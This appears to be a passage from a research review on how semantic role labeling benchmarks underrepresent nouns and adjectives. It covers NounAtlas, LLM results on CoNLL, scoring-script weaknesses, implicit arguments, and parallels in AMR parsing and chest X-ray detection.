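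Researchers can also keep PropBank's labels and tell the system what they mean. Conia, Barba and colleagues trained a language model to write definitions instead of labels. For "Mary gave the book to John", it describes Mary as the "giver" and the book as the "thing given". A program then finds the PropBank label with the closest definition. On CoNLL-2012 predicates whose senses were missing from the training data, this system had an F1 of 75.3 for senses and 62.4 for roles. There were only 369 such predicates, and they came from ordinary text rather than dictionary examples, so these scores can't be compared directly with CN-22's 28.9 for the roles of unseen verbs. Definitions also let the researchers train one system on PropBank and FrameNet together, which raised its F1 on CoNLL-2009's out-of-domain test from 85.6 to 86.3.

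## Have new training data or large language models closed the gap?

CN-22 scored 16.4 on the roles of nouns in OntoNotes when trained on verbs alone, and 76.1 when noun training data was added. Labelling more of the neglected predicate types is therefore the obvious remedy, but labelling by hand is slow. NounAtlas, a large recent effort, produced its training data mostly by machine, by rewriting sentences so that a noun expresses what a verb had expressed.

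### How NounAtlas turns verbs into nouns

Navigli and colleagues first needed a list of nouns that describe events. WordNet arranges its noun senses in a hierarchy from general to specific, so they picked the most general senses that describe events, two of "event" and two of "process". Those four and everything below them came to 10,086 senses, nearly twice the 5,334 that Orlando and colleagues had added to VerbAtlas. The list includes "work" in the sense of an activity but not "worker".

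They then assigned the noun senses to VerbAtlas frames, by a method that depended on how WordNet links each noun to verbs.

| WordNet links the noun sense to | Noun senses | Choice of frame |
|---|---|---|
| verbs in one frame | 3,053 | copied from the verb |
| verbs in several frames | 1,129 | made by hand from those frames |
| no verb | 5,904 | made by hand, usually from five suggestions |

The suggestions came from a model that compares dictionary definitions. The annotator chose one of its five suggestions for 88% of the senses, including its first suggestion for 49%, and found a frame for all but 28 senses. To check the automatic method, someone classified 100 senses from the first group without seeing the links. Their choices matched the automatic ones for 82 senses, and on inspection another 17 of the automatic choices were equally valid. VerbAtlas frames overlap, so two people can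 reasonably disagree. For example, one annotator put "examination" in the frame ANALYZE and another put it in VERIFY.

The training sentences came from SemCor, a corpus in which people marked the WordNet sense of each word. For 36,295 occurrences of verbs with a suitable noun, Navigli and colleagues asked Google's Gemini-Pro to rewrite the sentence using that noun. A program checked that each answer contained a permitted noun, and 29,221 passed. An existing SRL system labelled the roles in the original sentence, and another program copied each role to the most similar stretch of words in the new one. The researchers discarded any sentence that had lost a role, which left 28,055.

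An expert corrected 500 of these sentences by hand to make a test set. About 95% of the frames and role labels needed no change, but the expert changed the boundaries of 23% of the arguments. In one case the program had marked "her shoulders" instead of "of her shoulders". The uncorrected training sentences presumably contain boundary errors at the same rate. An argument counts as correct only if its boundaries are exactly right, so a system that reproduced the automatic labels perfectly would score no more than about 77 for roles on this test set.

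### Better on nouns, unchanged on OntoNotes

Navigli and colleagues trained three versions of an SRL system that Conia and Navigli had published in 2020, two years before CN-22. They trained one on OntoNotes, with its labels converted to VerbAtlas, one on the new noun sentences, and one on both.

| Training data | New noun test: overall F1 | New noun test: roles F1 | OntoNotes: overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
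| Verbs (OntoNotes) | 58.2 | 61.3 | 89.6 |
| Nouns (NounAtlas) | 71.9 | 75.7 | – |
| Both | 72.4 | 76.4 | 89.5 |

Adding the noun sentences to the verb data raises the overall score on nouns by 14.2 points and lowers the OntoNotes score by 0.1. A team choosing between the two systems by OntoNotes score would have no reason to prefer the one that is much better on nouns. Because the extra data does almost no harm to verbs, one system can handle both. The role scores of 75.7 and 76.4 are close to the limit of about 77 set by the boundary errors. Correcting the training sentences might raise them further.

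Navigli and colleagues do not define the overall score. It can't be a pooled F1 of predicates and roles, because the version trained on nouns has an overall score of 71.9, which is below its F1 for both predicates (98.1) and roles (75.7). On the noun test, each version's overall score is about 95% of its role score, which could happen if an argument counted only when the predicate's frame was also right. That rule can't apply to the OntoNotes scores, where the overall score is higher than the role score. The role scores are easier to interpret, and they show a similar gain of 15.1 points.

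### Why the verb-trained version finds too many predicates

The version trained on verbs has a recall of 57.3 for predicates but a precision of only 13.5, so it returned about 4.2 predicates for every one in the reference labels (57.3 / 13.5). Navigli and colleagues don't explain this, but the way they made the test suggests a reason. The reference labels for a rewritten sentence cover the noun that Gemini-Pro introduced. The sentence usually still contains verbs, and a system trained on OntoNotes will label them. The test counts those labels as errors, even though they may be correct.

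If so, the precision of 13.5 is a poor measure of how well the system handles nouns. The role scores seem unaffected, because the same version has a role precision of 66.6, which would be impossible if the scorer had counted the arguments of all those extra verbs as wrong.

The version trained on both kinds of data returned only about 1.2 predicates for each labelled noun. It had also learned to label verbs from OntoNotes, and its predicate recall on the OntoNotes test is still 94.4. It apparently ignores most verbs in the rewritten sentences, as it learned to do from its noun training data, but still labels them in OntoNotes, so it must be able to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The system may also have learned a good deal about nouns, but some of what it learned is specific to sentences rewritten by a language model.

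### Rewritten sentences and ordinary ones

The test sentences come from the same process as the training sentences, so the noun scores mostly measure performance on new examples of the kind seen in training. In one test sentence, a girl "hugging her shoulders" became a girl "performing an embrace of her shoulders", a phrase few writers would use. The girl is still the grammatical subject, which a system trained on verbs would usually label as the agent. But in "the nightly news broadcast of Channel Nine", the agent comes last.

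The selection rules make the test easier in other ways. The researchers discarded sentences that had lost a role, so the nouns in the test have all the arguments that the original verbs had, whereas writers often leave a noun's arguments unstated. The sentences also use only nouns with a clear link to a verb (the first row of the table above), which make up 30% of the inventory.

The training and test data may also overlap. A SemCor sentence with three suitable verbs could produce three rewritten versions, each with a different noun. Navigli and colleagues removed the 500 test sentences from the training data, but don't say they removed other versions of the same sentences. A system could therefore have trained on nearly the same words as a test sentence, though with a different predicate labelled.

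The verb-trained version scored 61.3 on the roles of nouns, which supports the suspicion that this test is easy. CN-22 trained on verbs scored only 16.4 on nouns in OntoNotes and 34.6 on nouns in PB-Examples. The comparison is loose, because the systems and role inventories differ. The "verb" training data may also have contained some nouns, since about 6% of the predicates in CoNLL-2012 are nouns and the paper does not mention removing them. But those differences alone probably don't explain the 45-point gap between the nouns in this test and those in OntoNotes.

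Navigli and colleagues report no score on nouns in ordinary news or clinical notes, so it is unclear how much of the gain carries over to such text. They also leave adjectives to future work, so NounAtlas does not help with the predicate type on which CN-22 did worst.

### Question-and-answer labelling of natural text

Better evidence on ordinary text comes from question-based SRL, which replaces role labels with questions and answers. For the noun "confrontation" in "Both were shot in the confrontation with police", one question is "Who confronted with something?" and the answer is "Both". Questions about nouns use the related verb, so annotations for nouns and verbs share a format and need no inventory to connect them.

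In *QASem Parsing*, Klein, Hirsch and colleagues (2022) trained the language model T5 to write these questions and answers. They had 9,226 noun predicates and 95,253 verb predicates, so they repeated each noun example 14 times to balance the two. The model did significantly better without labels marking each predicate as a noun or a verb, which suggests that much of what it learned applied to both.

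Klein and colleagues used the smallest version of T5. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter version on the same verb and noun datasets. They report separate scores for verbs and nouns, along with the gains over the earlier model, so readers can calculate the earlier model's scores.

| Model | F1, verbs | F1, nouns | Gap |
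|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small (2022) | 68.6 | 59.2 | 9.4 |
| T5-XL, 3 billion parameters (2024) | 75.9 | 72.4 | 3.5 |

The larger model improved by 13.2 points on nouns and 7.3 on verbs, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap between them. People also find nouns harder. Agreement between workers was 77 for nouns in QANom, the source of the noun data, and 84 for verbs. By that standard, the larger model is closer to human performance on nouns than on verbs, although agreement between workers isn't quite the same as a score against reference labels.

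These scores show only that the model finds the right words, not that it assigns them the right roles. An answer counts if it overlaps enough with the reference answer, whatever the question. Finding a noun's arguments was already the easier part in 2017, when Marcheggiani and colleagues measured it separately on CoNLL-2009. Their system recognised the arguments of nouns with an F1 of 88.0 and those of verbs with 91.2. That gap of 3.2 points is about the same as Cattan and colleagues found seven years later. The system had more trouble assigning roles to the nouns' arguments. In one example, it found every argument of the noun "pressure" but gave "selling" the wrong role.

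The question-based tests also supply the predicates in advance and include only nouns with a related verb. A narrower task can produce even higher scores. Meyers reports an F1 of 91.7 on NomBank's partitive nouns, such as "percent", but the system had to find only one argument, ARG1.

### Large language models on the standard benchmarks

SRL was difficult for the large language models behind chatbots, which write text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to report better results with one of these models than the best earlier systems had achieved on the full task. It used Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The model first rewrites the sentence with marks around each predicate, then rewrites it again with tags around each predicate's arguments. At both steps it receives relevant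 entries from the role inventory and can correct its own output.

The model scored 89.07 on CoNLL-2009 after fine-tuning (further training on the benchmark's own training set), without being given the positions of the predicates. The previous best was 88.70. With the same instructions but no fine-tuning, the model scored 2.17.

The frozen model may have been able to tell who did what to whom despite its low score. CoNLL-2009 marks only what its grammar treats as the main word of each argument. In "played by Kim Cattrall", one of Li and colleagues' examples, the correct ARG0 is the word "by". A model that answered "Kim Cattrall" would have understood the phrase but would get no credit. The model must also know what ARG0 means, copy the sentence and place the tags correctly.

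Larger models had the same difficulty. On a Chinese benchmark, frozen GPT-4o scored 10.1 and frozen DeepSeek-V3 scored 21.4, while a fine-tuned model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.1. But Li and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which ChatGPT scored 84.8 on CoNLL-2009 when it was shown similar sentences with their labels and told which words were predicates. Their own frozen Llama3-8B scored 4.4 when told the predicates. The models and prompts differ, but the contrast suggests that a frozen model's score depends heavily on whether the prompt shows it the labelling conventions.

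*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) also found that training on ordinary text helps models identify semantic roles. The study trained four small language models on Wikipedia text, froze each model's main layers, and then trained only its word representations and a simple output layer to answer questions about roles. The models scored between 36 and 45, compared with 24 to 26 for identical models whose frozen layers had random weights. The difference of 12 to 19 points must come from the Wikipedia training, because the frozen layers were never trained on role labels. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the scores to between 45 and 66.

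Griffiths and Musolesi used a question-based dataset that covers only verbs, so it leaves out nouns that act as predicates. In their opening example, "The dog took a long walk in the park", the questions are about "took", and "a long walk" is the answer to "What did someone take?" PropBank's current rules would make "walk" the predicate.

### What the overall scores allow us to infer about nouns

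Li and colleagues do not report scores by predicate type, although Marcheggiani and colleagues did for the same benchmark eight years earlier. The formula for pooled F1 still puts some limits on what the noun score could be.

About 39% of the arguments in CoNLL-2009 belong to nouns. Even if the fine-tuned model had labelled every verb argument perfectly, it would have needed a noun score of about 72 to reach its overall score of 89.07, since (89.07 − 61) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 72. Its real noun score must be higher, because its verb score was surely below 100. If it scored 92 on verbs, for example, it scored about 84 on nouns. The fine-tuned model is therefore fairly good at the nouns in this benchmark, most of which come from the same newspaper as its training data.

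The same calculation is much less informative for CoNLL-2012. Nouns are 6% of the predicates there, and they carry about 4% of the role score's weight if they have as few labelled arguments as in the revised OntoNotes test. The model could have reached its overall score of 85.61 with a verb score of about 89 and a noun score of zero, or with a verb score of 85 and a perfect noun score.

Li and colleagues' method might help with nouns in particular. In one example, their system looks up the noun "campaign" in PropBank and adds to the prompt that "the verb 'campaign'" means to work towards a goal. The wording is wrong for that sentence, where "campaign" is a noun, but it gives the model the link between noun and verb that CN-22 had to learn from examples. Without results by type, we can't tell whether this helped.

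### When the test sentences are in the dictionary

PB-Examples and PB-Unseen, the test sets on which CN-22 failed, may not be a fair test of a current language model in a system like Li and colleagues'. The test sentences come from PropBank's frame files, and such a system looks up predicates in those same files.

A system can fairly use the definitions and role descriptions in a frame file, because anyone who wants PropBank labels can consult PropBank. But if it retrieved the whole entry for an unfamiliar sense, it would also retrieve the example sentences, which might include the test sentence with its correct labels. The system could then score very well by copying those labels.

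This kind of leakage does not affect Li and colleagues' results, because their published prompts contain only definitions and role descriptions and they did not test on PB-Examples. Anyone who used their method on that test set would first have to rule out leakage.

A language model that looks nothing up may still have been trained on the sentences. PropBank publishes its frame files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and developers train language models on huge amounts of public text. A model trained on the files might have memorised some of the labelled examples. PB-Unseen does not avoid this problem, because all its sentences are in the files.

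Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a developer could check by writing new sentences for the same rolesets. If a model did much better on PropBank's own examples than on new sentences of similar difficulty, a likely reason would be that it had memorised the examples. The new sentences would also make a better test than the old ones.

### Tests of newer models on nouns

In 2026, Davidov and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on verbs and event nouns in Hebrew, Russian and French. They gave each model a few worked examples and compared it with much smaller models that they had fine-tuned for each language. The scores below are F1.

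| | Hebrew | Russian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments: GPT-4o | 66.3 | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| Finding arguments: Llama 4 Maverick | 61.6 | 60.1 | 52.6 |
| Finding arguments: fine-tuned | 63.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Arguments with the right question: GPT-4o | 38.3 | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| Arguments with the right question: Llama 4 Maverick | 38.8 | 45.0 | 30.7 |
| Arguments with the right question: fine-tuned | 51.7 | 58.1 | 57.2 |

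GPT-4o found arguments about as well as the fine-tuned models, with no statistically significant differences between them, but it did clearly worse when the question had to match too. As with NounAtlas, however, the test favours the fine-tuned models, because its reference answers are corrected output from the same automatic process that produced their training data. Those models had learned the wording of the questions that process generates. The automatic scoring is also strict. Davidov and colleagues checked 50 Hebrew answers that had failed only on the question and judged half of them acceptable.

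Davidov and colleagues report only combined scores for verbs and nouns, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4o did worse on nouns. They could have separated the results, because they used different prompts for the two types. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since.

None of these tests from 2025 and 2026 gives separate role scores for verbs and nouns, and none covers adjectives. Other tests may exist, but the published results discussed above do not show whether current language models have closed the gap.

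Some indirect evidence suggests that nouns remain harder to learn from text. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) built 96 artificial languages that express the same content with different grammars, and trained small language models from scratch on about 4 million sentences of each. They gave the models pairs of sentences, one correct and one with a grammatical error, and counted how often a model assigned the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

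| Marking that the models had to get right | In a clause ("John destroyed the city") | In a noun phrase ("John's destruction of the city") |
|---|---|---|
| The one who acts | 96.6% | 68.7% |
| The thing acted on | 97.9% | 90.1% |

The models had much more trouble with the agent of a noun than with the thing acted on. In these languages, as in English, a noun's participants can go unmentioned, which may leave a model with fewer complete examples to learn from. Some of the sentences meant to be incorrect also had a grammatical reading, so a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable choice. The experiment tests grammar, not role labelling, and the models are tiny by current standards. A far larger model is trained on many more nouns, and the improvement from T5-small to T5-XL suggests that larger models handle nouns better.

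Even this kind of evidence is missing for adjectives. A researcher could produce it by fine-tuning a language model on some of the labelled adjectives in the English Web Treebank and BOLT and testing it on the rest.

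## What else does the headline score hide?

A test set with plenty of labelled adjectives could still produce a misleadingly high score. Its sentences may be too similar to the training text, and its rules may give credit for wrong answers or let the system skip work it would have to do in use.

### One system on five test sets

In 2022, Pradhan and colleagues tested a neural system trained on OntoNotes with the labels from the CoNLL-2012 release. They ran it on the CoNLL-2012 test set, on the same test set with PropBank's revised labels, and on three other corpora.

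| Test set | Labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (CoNLL-2012) | original | 86.7 |
| OntoNotes | revised | 83.2 |
| English Web Treebank | revised | 80.5 |
| BOLT | revised | 80.1 |
| Brown | revised | 77.3 |

The first two rows cover the same text, so genre can't explain the 3.5-point drop between them. The revision added nouns and adjectives that were rare in the system's training data, but it also changed some existing labels. Pradhan and colleagues did not retrain the system or update the rolesets it uses as constraints, so the system could lose points simply for following the conventions it had learned.

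A rough calculation limits how much of the drop the added nouns can explain. By the earlier estimates, nouns have about 4% of the role score's weight in CoNLL-2012 and about 7% in the revised test set. If the system got every argument of the added nouns wrong, the extra 3 percentage points of weight would lower its score by about 2.6 points (86.7 × 0.03). If it scored 50 on them, the loss would be only about 1.1 points, and most of the drop would have to come from changed labels. Because the weights are uncertain, the added nouns could barely account for the whole drop, but only if the system got almost nothing right on them. Pradhan and colleagues did not publish a score for the predicates that both versions label or a score after retraining, either of which would help to separate the two causes.

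The other comparisons are cleaner, because the last four rows share one set of labels. Brown, which has only verbs, is 5.9 points below OntoNotes, and the drop on verbs alone is probably larger. If the system scored 50 on the nouns in OntoNotes, for example, reaching 83.2 overall would require about 85.7 on the verbs, 8.4 points above its score on Brown. The Brown comparison is the best evidence here that genre matters separately from predicate type. Pradhan and colleagues caution that Brown's edited prose, published before 1961, is only one kind of unfamiliar text.

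The web and BOLT scores are harder to interpret, because the larger numbers of nouns and adjectives in these corpora could explain the drop without any effect of genre. Suppose that the system scores 85.7 on verbs, 50 on nouns and 25 on adjectives in every genre, and that adjectives have as few labelled arguments as nouns. Its score would then fall to about 79.6 on the English Web Treebank and 80.4 on BOLT, close to the actual scores of 80.5 and 80.1. The noun and adjective scores are guesses, so this doesn't prove that genre had no effect.

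The conversational text in these corpora is also tidier than real speech. The CoNLL-2012 release omits restarts and repairs, so "He went to, to the store" becomes "He went to the store", and the revised release does the same. A system run on raw transcripts may well do worse than its score suggests.

### When "sell" counts as "buy"

Jindal and colleagues use the sentence "Yesterday, John bought a car" to show a weakness in the CoNLL-2009 scoring script. The correct sense is buy.01, with John as ARG0, the car as ARG1 and "yesterday" as a time modifier. If a system chooses sell.01 instead and assigns the same three role labels, the script gives it full marks, even though ARG0 of sell.01 is the seller and the output therefore means that John sold a car.

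The CoNLL-2009 Shared Task scoring script compares only the part of the sense label after the dot, so the "01" in sell.01 matches the "01" in buy.01. It also scores arguments independently of the sense. In the organisers' example, a system that picks the second sense of a verb instead of the first loses credit for the sense but keeps it for ARG0 and ARG1. The CoNLL-2005 script does not score senses.

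Comparing only the sense numbers made sense in the original competition, which gave systems the locations of the predicates. Given the word "bought", a system had to choose only among the senses of "buy", so the number was enough to identify one. Jindal and colleagues accept that the rules were design decisions rather than bugs. But some newer systems predict the whole label and can get the word itself wrong. On the CoNLL-2009 fiction sample, a system by Conia, Bacciu and Navigli (2021) labelled "overheat" as soothe.01, "tiring" as hiring.01 and "politeness" as minimalism.01, and the script counted all three as correct.

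Jindal and colleagues' metric, PriMeSRL, checks the whole sense label and gives no credit for numbered arguments when the predicate's sense is wrong. Modifiers such as time still get credit because they mean the same thing for every predicate. In the sell.01 example, PriMeSRL gives zero out of one for the sense and one out of three for the arguments.

PriMeSRL also changes how the script scores arguments split into separate pieces and words that refer back to an argument, such as "that" in "a road that leads nowhere". These changes have little effect. On CoNLL-2005, where wrong senses don't affect the score, PriMeSRL lowers the scores of three systems by less than a point. The much larger drops on CoNLL-2009 must therefore come mainly from wrong senses.

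Jindal and colleagues rescored four sets of results on CoNLL-2009. One came from Conia, Bacciu and Navigli's system and another from a system that Jindal helped build in 2022. The other two came from a system by Blloshmi, Conia and colleagues (2021), which writes its labels as text in either a flat or a nested format. The table gives F1 for arguments, with each system's rank in brackets.

| System | News, old rule | News, PriMeSRL | Fiction, old rule | Fiction, PriMeSRL |
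|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blloshmi, flat | 90.2 (1) | 88.0 (1) | 83.0 (2) | 76.9 (1) |
| Jindal | 89.6 (2) | 86.6 (3) | 83.0 (1) | 74.1 (2) |
| Conia, Bacciu and Navigli | 89.5 (3) | 86.6 (2) | 81.9 (3) | 72.5 (4) |
| Blloshmi, nested | 85.4 (4) | 83.1 (4) | 79.1 (4) | 72.7 (3) |

The change of rank on news is trivial, since less than a tenth of a point separates second from third under PriMeSRL. The differences are larger on fiction, where the top two systems are nearly tied under the old rule but the flat version leads by 2.8 points under the new one. Conia, Bacciu and Navigli's system leads the nested version by 2.8 points under the old rule and loses that lead under the new one. Someone choosing a system for unfamiliar text could reasonably choose differently after seeing the stricter scores.

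PriMeSRL may be too strict. The same system labelled "stare" as look.01, and the person who stares is presumably ARG0 in both senses, yet the metric penalises this error as heavily as swapping a buyer for a seller. Users could also repair some mistakes themselves. If a system labels "overheat" as soothe.01, a simple program can use the word in the sentence to change the label to overheat.01. The old rule in effect scores the output as if someone had already made this repair. The usefulness of a system's output probably lies somewhere between the two scores, depending on what the user does with the labels.

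Many evaluations still leave out predicate senses. Li and colleagues left them out of their 2025 tests of Llama3, so even their record score does not show whether the model correctly identified the event each predicate described.

### Finding the predicates

Many published scores also come from tests in which the predicates are already marked. *Jointly Predicting Predicates and Arguments in Neural Semantic Role Labeling*, a 2018 paper, reports results both with and without marked predicates. A system that works without them is called end-to-end. In *Semantic Role Labeling as Dependency Parsing*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2021) note that researchers more often report results with the predicates given. They tested the same kind of RoBERTa-based model both ways.

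| Test set | F1, predicates given | F1, end-to-end | Loss in precision | Loss in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2005, news | 89.5 | 88.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| CoNLL-2005, fiction | 83.6 | 81.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| CoNLL-2012 | 88.3 | 86.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The first two rows involve only verbs, so the difficulty isn't limited to nouns. F1 drops about twice as much on fiction (2.5 points) as on news (1.2). On CoNLL-2009, the fine-tuned Llama3 model also loses more on fiction (4.9 points) than on news (2.8).

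Precision falls more than recall on every test set, so the model's main problem is finding too many predicates. Every argument it attaches to an extra predicate counts as wrong. On CoNLL-2012, some of those extra predicates may be real, because the annotators did not mark many event nouns that PropBank's editors later marked. A system that correctly finds one of these nouns loses points.

These losses would probably be larger on a test with more nouns, since even people find it hard to decide which nouns describe events. On CoNLL-2008, which includes both verbs and nouns, the system in *A Full End-to-End Semantic Role Labeler, Syntax-agnostic Over Syntax-aware?* (2018) had an F1 of 89.4 for finding predicates and choosing their senses, so it had already made mistakes before it labelled any arguments.

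End-to-end scores need checking too. In *Fast and Accurate End-to-End Span-based Semantic Role Labeling*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2021) found that the developers of a 2018 system had misused the official CoNLL-2005 script in their end-to-end tests, which made the system's precision look much higher than it was. The developers confirmed the mistake, and Zhou and colleagues then rescored the released models and published corrected results.

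### Arguments that the annotators left out

A system can get every label right and still miss much of what a reader understands. In one newspaper article, several sentences describe the company Olivetti exporting equipment to the Soviet Union. A later sentence refers to the legality of "these sales". Readers know that Olivetti was the seller, but NomBank does not label it as an argument of "sales", because the name is in an earlier sentence. Linguists call such a participant an implicit argument.

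In *Semantic Role Labeling of Implicit Arguments for Nominal Predicates* (2012), Gerber and Chai measured how much NomBank leaves out in this way. They took 1,247 occurrences of ten nouns, including "bid", "sale", "loan" and "price". For each role that NomBank had left empty, they searched the same sentence and all earlier ones for a phrase that could fill it. NomBank's labels filled 28.0% of the available roles, and including the implicit arguments raised the figure to 47.8%. The share rose from 27% to 74% for "bid", but only from 8% to 21% for "fund".

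These figures don't apply to nouns in general. Gerber and Chai chose common nouns whose related verbs usually have more labelled arguments than the nouns do, because they expected those nouns to have many implicit arguments. As they expected, the average rose from 1.1 arguments per noun in NomBank to 1.9 after the new annotation, almost the same as the 2.0 of the related verbs. Much of the difference between these nouns and their related verbs therefore came from where the annotators had looked. Nouns in OntoNotes have only about 60% as many labelled arguments as verbs, and labelling their implicit arguments would give nouns more weight in the score.

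Reading one sentence at a time is only part of the problem, because about 56% of the implicit arguments were in the same sentence as the noun, outside the phrases where NomBank's annotators look for arguments. About 90% were in that sentence or the three before it.

On these ten nouns, a system that reproduced NomBank's labels perfectly would have an F1 of 100 against the existing annotations. Against the fuller annotations, its precision would still be 100, but its recall would be 59 (28.0 ÷ 47.8) and its F1 would fall to about 74.

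People often disagree about implicit arguments, which gave benchmark designers a practical reason to leave them out. A student relabelled part of Gerber and Chai's data, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.64. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers often treat values below 0.67 as low. Most disagreements were about whether the text contained a suitable phrase. Where both sets of labels included one, kappa rose to 0.93.

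Gerber and Chai's system had an F1 of 50.3 on implicit arguments, even though it received the correct labels for all the explicit ones. The student scored 56.0 on a smaller sample when limited to the same stretch of text, and 64.2 without that limit. Language models are much better now than in 2012, but *Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions* (2025) found that models working from video and text still often failed to track ingredients from one step to the next. Its tests included GPT-4o, but the strongest current models may do much better.

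### Why the drops cannot simply be added

Each of these comparisons changes only one condition. In use, several conditions change together, and the score can then fall by more than the sum of the separate drops. Conia, Bacciu and Navigli's system scores 89.5 on news under the old scoring rule. Moving to fiction lowers that score by 7.6 points, and applying the stricter rule to news lowers it by 2.9. Subtracting both drops gives 79.0, but the system's actual score on fiction under the stricter rule is 72.5. The other three sets of results are also lower than this method predicts, by 3.9 to 5.9 points.

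The two changes reinforce each other because the stricter rule penalises each wrong sense more heavily, and a change of genre produces more wrong senses. PriMeSRL counts about 4.5% of this system's senses as wrong on news and 19.1% on fiction. Wrong senses are therefore over four times as common on fiction, and the stricter rule lowers the score by 9.4 points there, compared with 2.9 on news. Finding predicates is also harder in unfamiliar text. For Zhang and colleagues' model, adding the separate drops predicts an end-to-end score of 82.4 on fiction, but the actual score is 81.1.

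Other combinations of problems can lower a score by less than the sum of their separate effects. Jindal and colleagues told every system where the predicates were, so the score of 72.5 would probably be lower on raw text. But the predicates that a system fails to find may be the same unusual ones whose senses it gets wrong. Suppose a system would lose 10 of 100 arguments from missed predicates alone and 10 from wrong senses alone. Together, these errors would lose it 20 arguments if they fell on different predicates, but only 10 if they fell on the same ones, because both would affect the same 10 arguments.

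The size of a drop also depends on the system's original score. Counting implicit arguments would lower a perfect score on Gerber and Chai's ten nouns by 26 points. A system with a precision and recall of 76 on the existing labels would lose 20 points, falling to about 56. So the drop measured on one system is only a rough guide to the drop for another.

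## Do other AI benchmarks have the same fault?

A skewed test set misleads people only if systems do worse on the cases it underrepresents. Researchers have demonstrated both the skew and the weaker performance in parsing sentences into meaning graphs and in reading X-rays. The evidence is mixed for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, where the skew towards small repairs seems to matter more than the concentration in a few projects. For benchmarks of AI agents in general, researchers have measured the skew but not its effect on scores.

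### Meaning graphs

The closest parallel to SRL is parsing sentences into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), whose graphs use PropBank's rolesets. In each graph, nodes represent concepts and labelled edges represent the relations between them. The standard score, Smatch, breaks each graph into small pieces, such as two nodes and the edge that joins them, and calculates a pooled F1 over these pieces.

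*AMR Parsing is Far from Solved* (Groschwitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GrAPES, a test suite covering 36 kinds of difficulty, and tests three parsers on it. The best parser, AMRBart, had a Smatch score of 84 on the standard test set, about as high as the reported agreement between human annotators. The table shows how often it produced the correct label or edge in some of the GrAPES categories.

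| What the parser had to produce | Test items | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent predicate senses | 1,654 | 86 |
| Rare predicate senses | 56 | 45 |
| Unseen predicate senses | 40 | 0 |
| Rare node labels, such as "centrifuge" | 676 | 69 |
| Unseen node labels, such as "gown" | 117 | 45 |
| Rare edges for ARG2 and above | 40 | 35 |
| Unseen edges for ARG2 and above | 36 | 33 |

AMRBart identified the right word 91% of the time even when the sense was rare, so most of its mistakes were in the sense number. These mistakes barely affect Smatch. When Groschwitz and colleagues recalculated it without counting sense numbers, AMRBart still scored 84. Structural errors can also lower the score only slightly. If a parser reads "The mechanic ran across the room to the centrifuge", which is part of a longer sentence, as describing a room that leads to the centrifuge, and gets the rest right, its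 Smatch is 92.

The three parsers scored zero on unseen senses because PropBank's sense numbers are arbitrary and none of the parsers looked them up. A parser that has never seen fill-in-07 can't work out the "07" from the meaning of the sentence. GrAPES also leaves sense 01 out of this category, so a parser gains nothing by defaulting to the first sense. PB-Unseen does include first senses, and CN-22 scored 51.1 on its unseen verb senses. This fits the earlier suggestion that some of CN-22's correct answers there were guesses, although CN-22 and the parsers are too different for the comparison to prove it.

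Groschwitz and colleagues summarise AMRBart's performance on rare and unseen words as 38, far below its headline score of 84. But the 38 is a plain average of the last six rows of the table, so the 40 unseen senses count as much as the 676 rare node labels. Weighting each row by its number of items gives about 59. The parser is weak on rare words, but the apparent size of that weakness depends on the mix of items, as does the headline score.

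Four of those six categories come from the standard test set. Their items had too little weight in the total score but could have been scored separately. Unseen senses and unseen edges were too scarce for that, so Groschwitz and colleagues wrote new sentences. In OntoNotes, nouns likewise have too little weight in the total, and adjectives are too scarce to score separately. The parallel covers only rarity, however, because GrAPES does not compare verbs with nouns or adjectives.

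AMR parsers have not improved much since then. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) reports a Smatch score of 83.6 for a parser published in 2024. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) uses language models to repair parsers' mistakes. It relies on GrAPES because the standard test set is mostly everyday language and has few semantically complex sentences.

### X-rays with and without a chest drain

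In medical imaging, the neglected group can be the most important one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a system for detecting pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Its developer had trained it on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions.

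A radiologist reviewed the system's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. CXR14 has no label for drains, so the radiologist labelled them in the test images. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system has an AUC of 1.

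| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC | Share of the system's positive calls that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | – |

A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed, so the relevant score for software meant to catch an untreated and possibly life-threatening pneumothorax is the 0.77 for patients without drains. A paper that reported only the total would give 0.87. If the researchers compared both groups with the same pneumothorax-free X-rays, that total should be the weighted average of the two groups' scores, or about 0.91, and they do not explain the difference.

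The system had apparently learned to treat the drain as a sign of the disease. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues found the same bias in other systems trained on public data. According to a summary from the European Society of Radiology, they reduced the bias by training on images in which experts had marked the pneumothorax itself.

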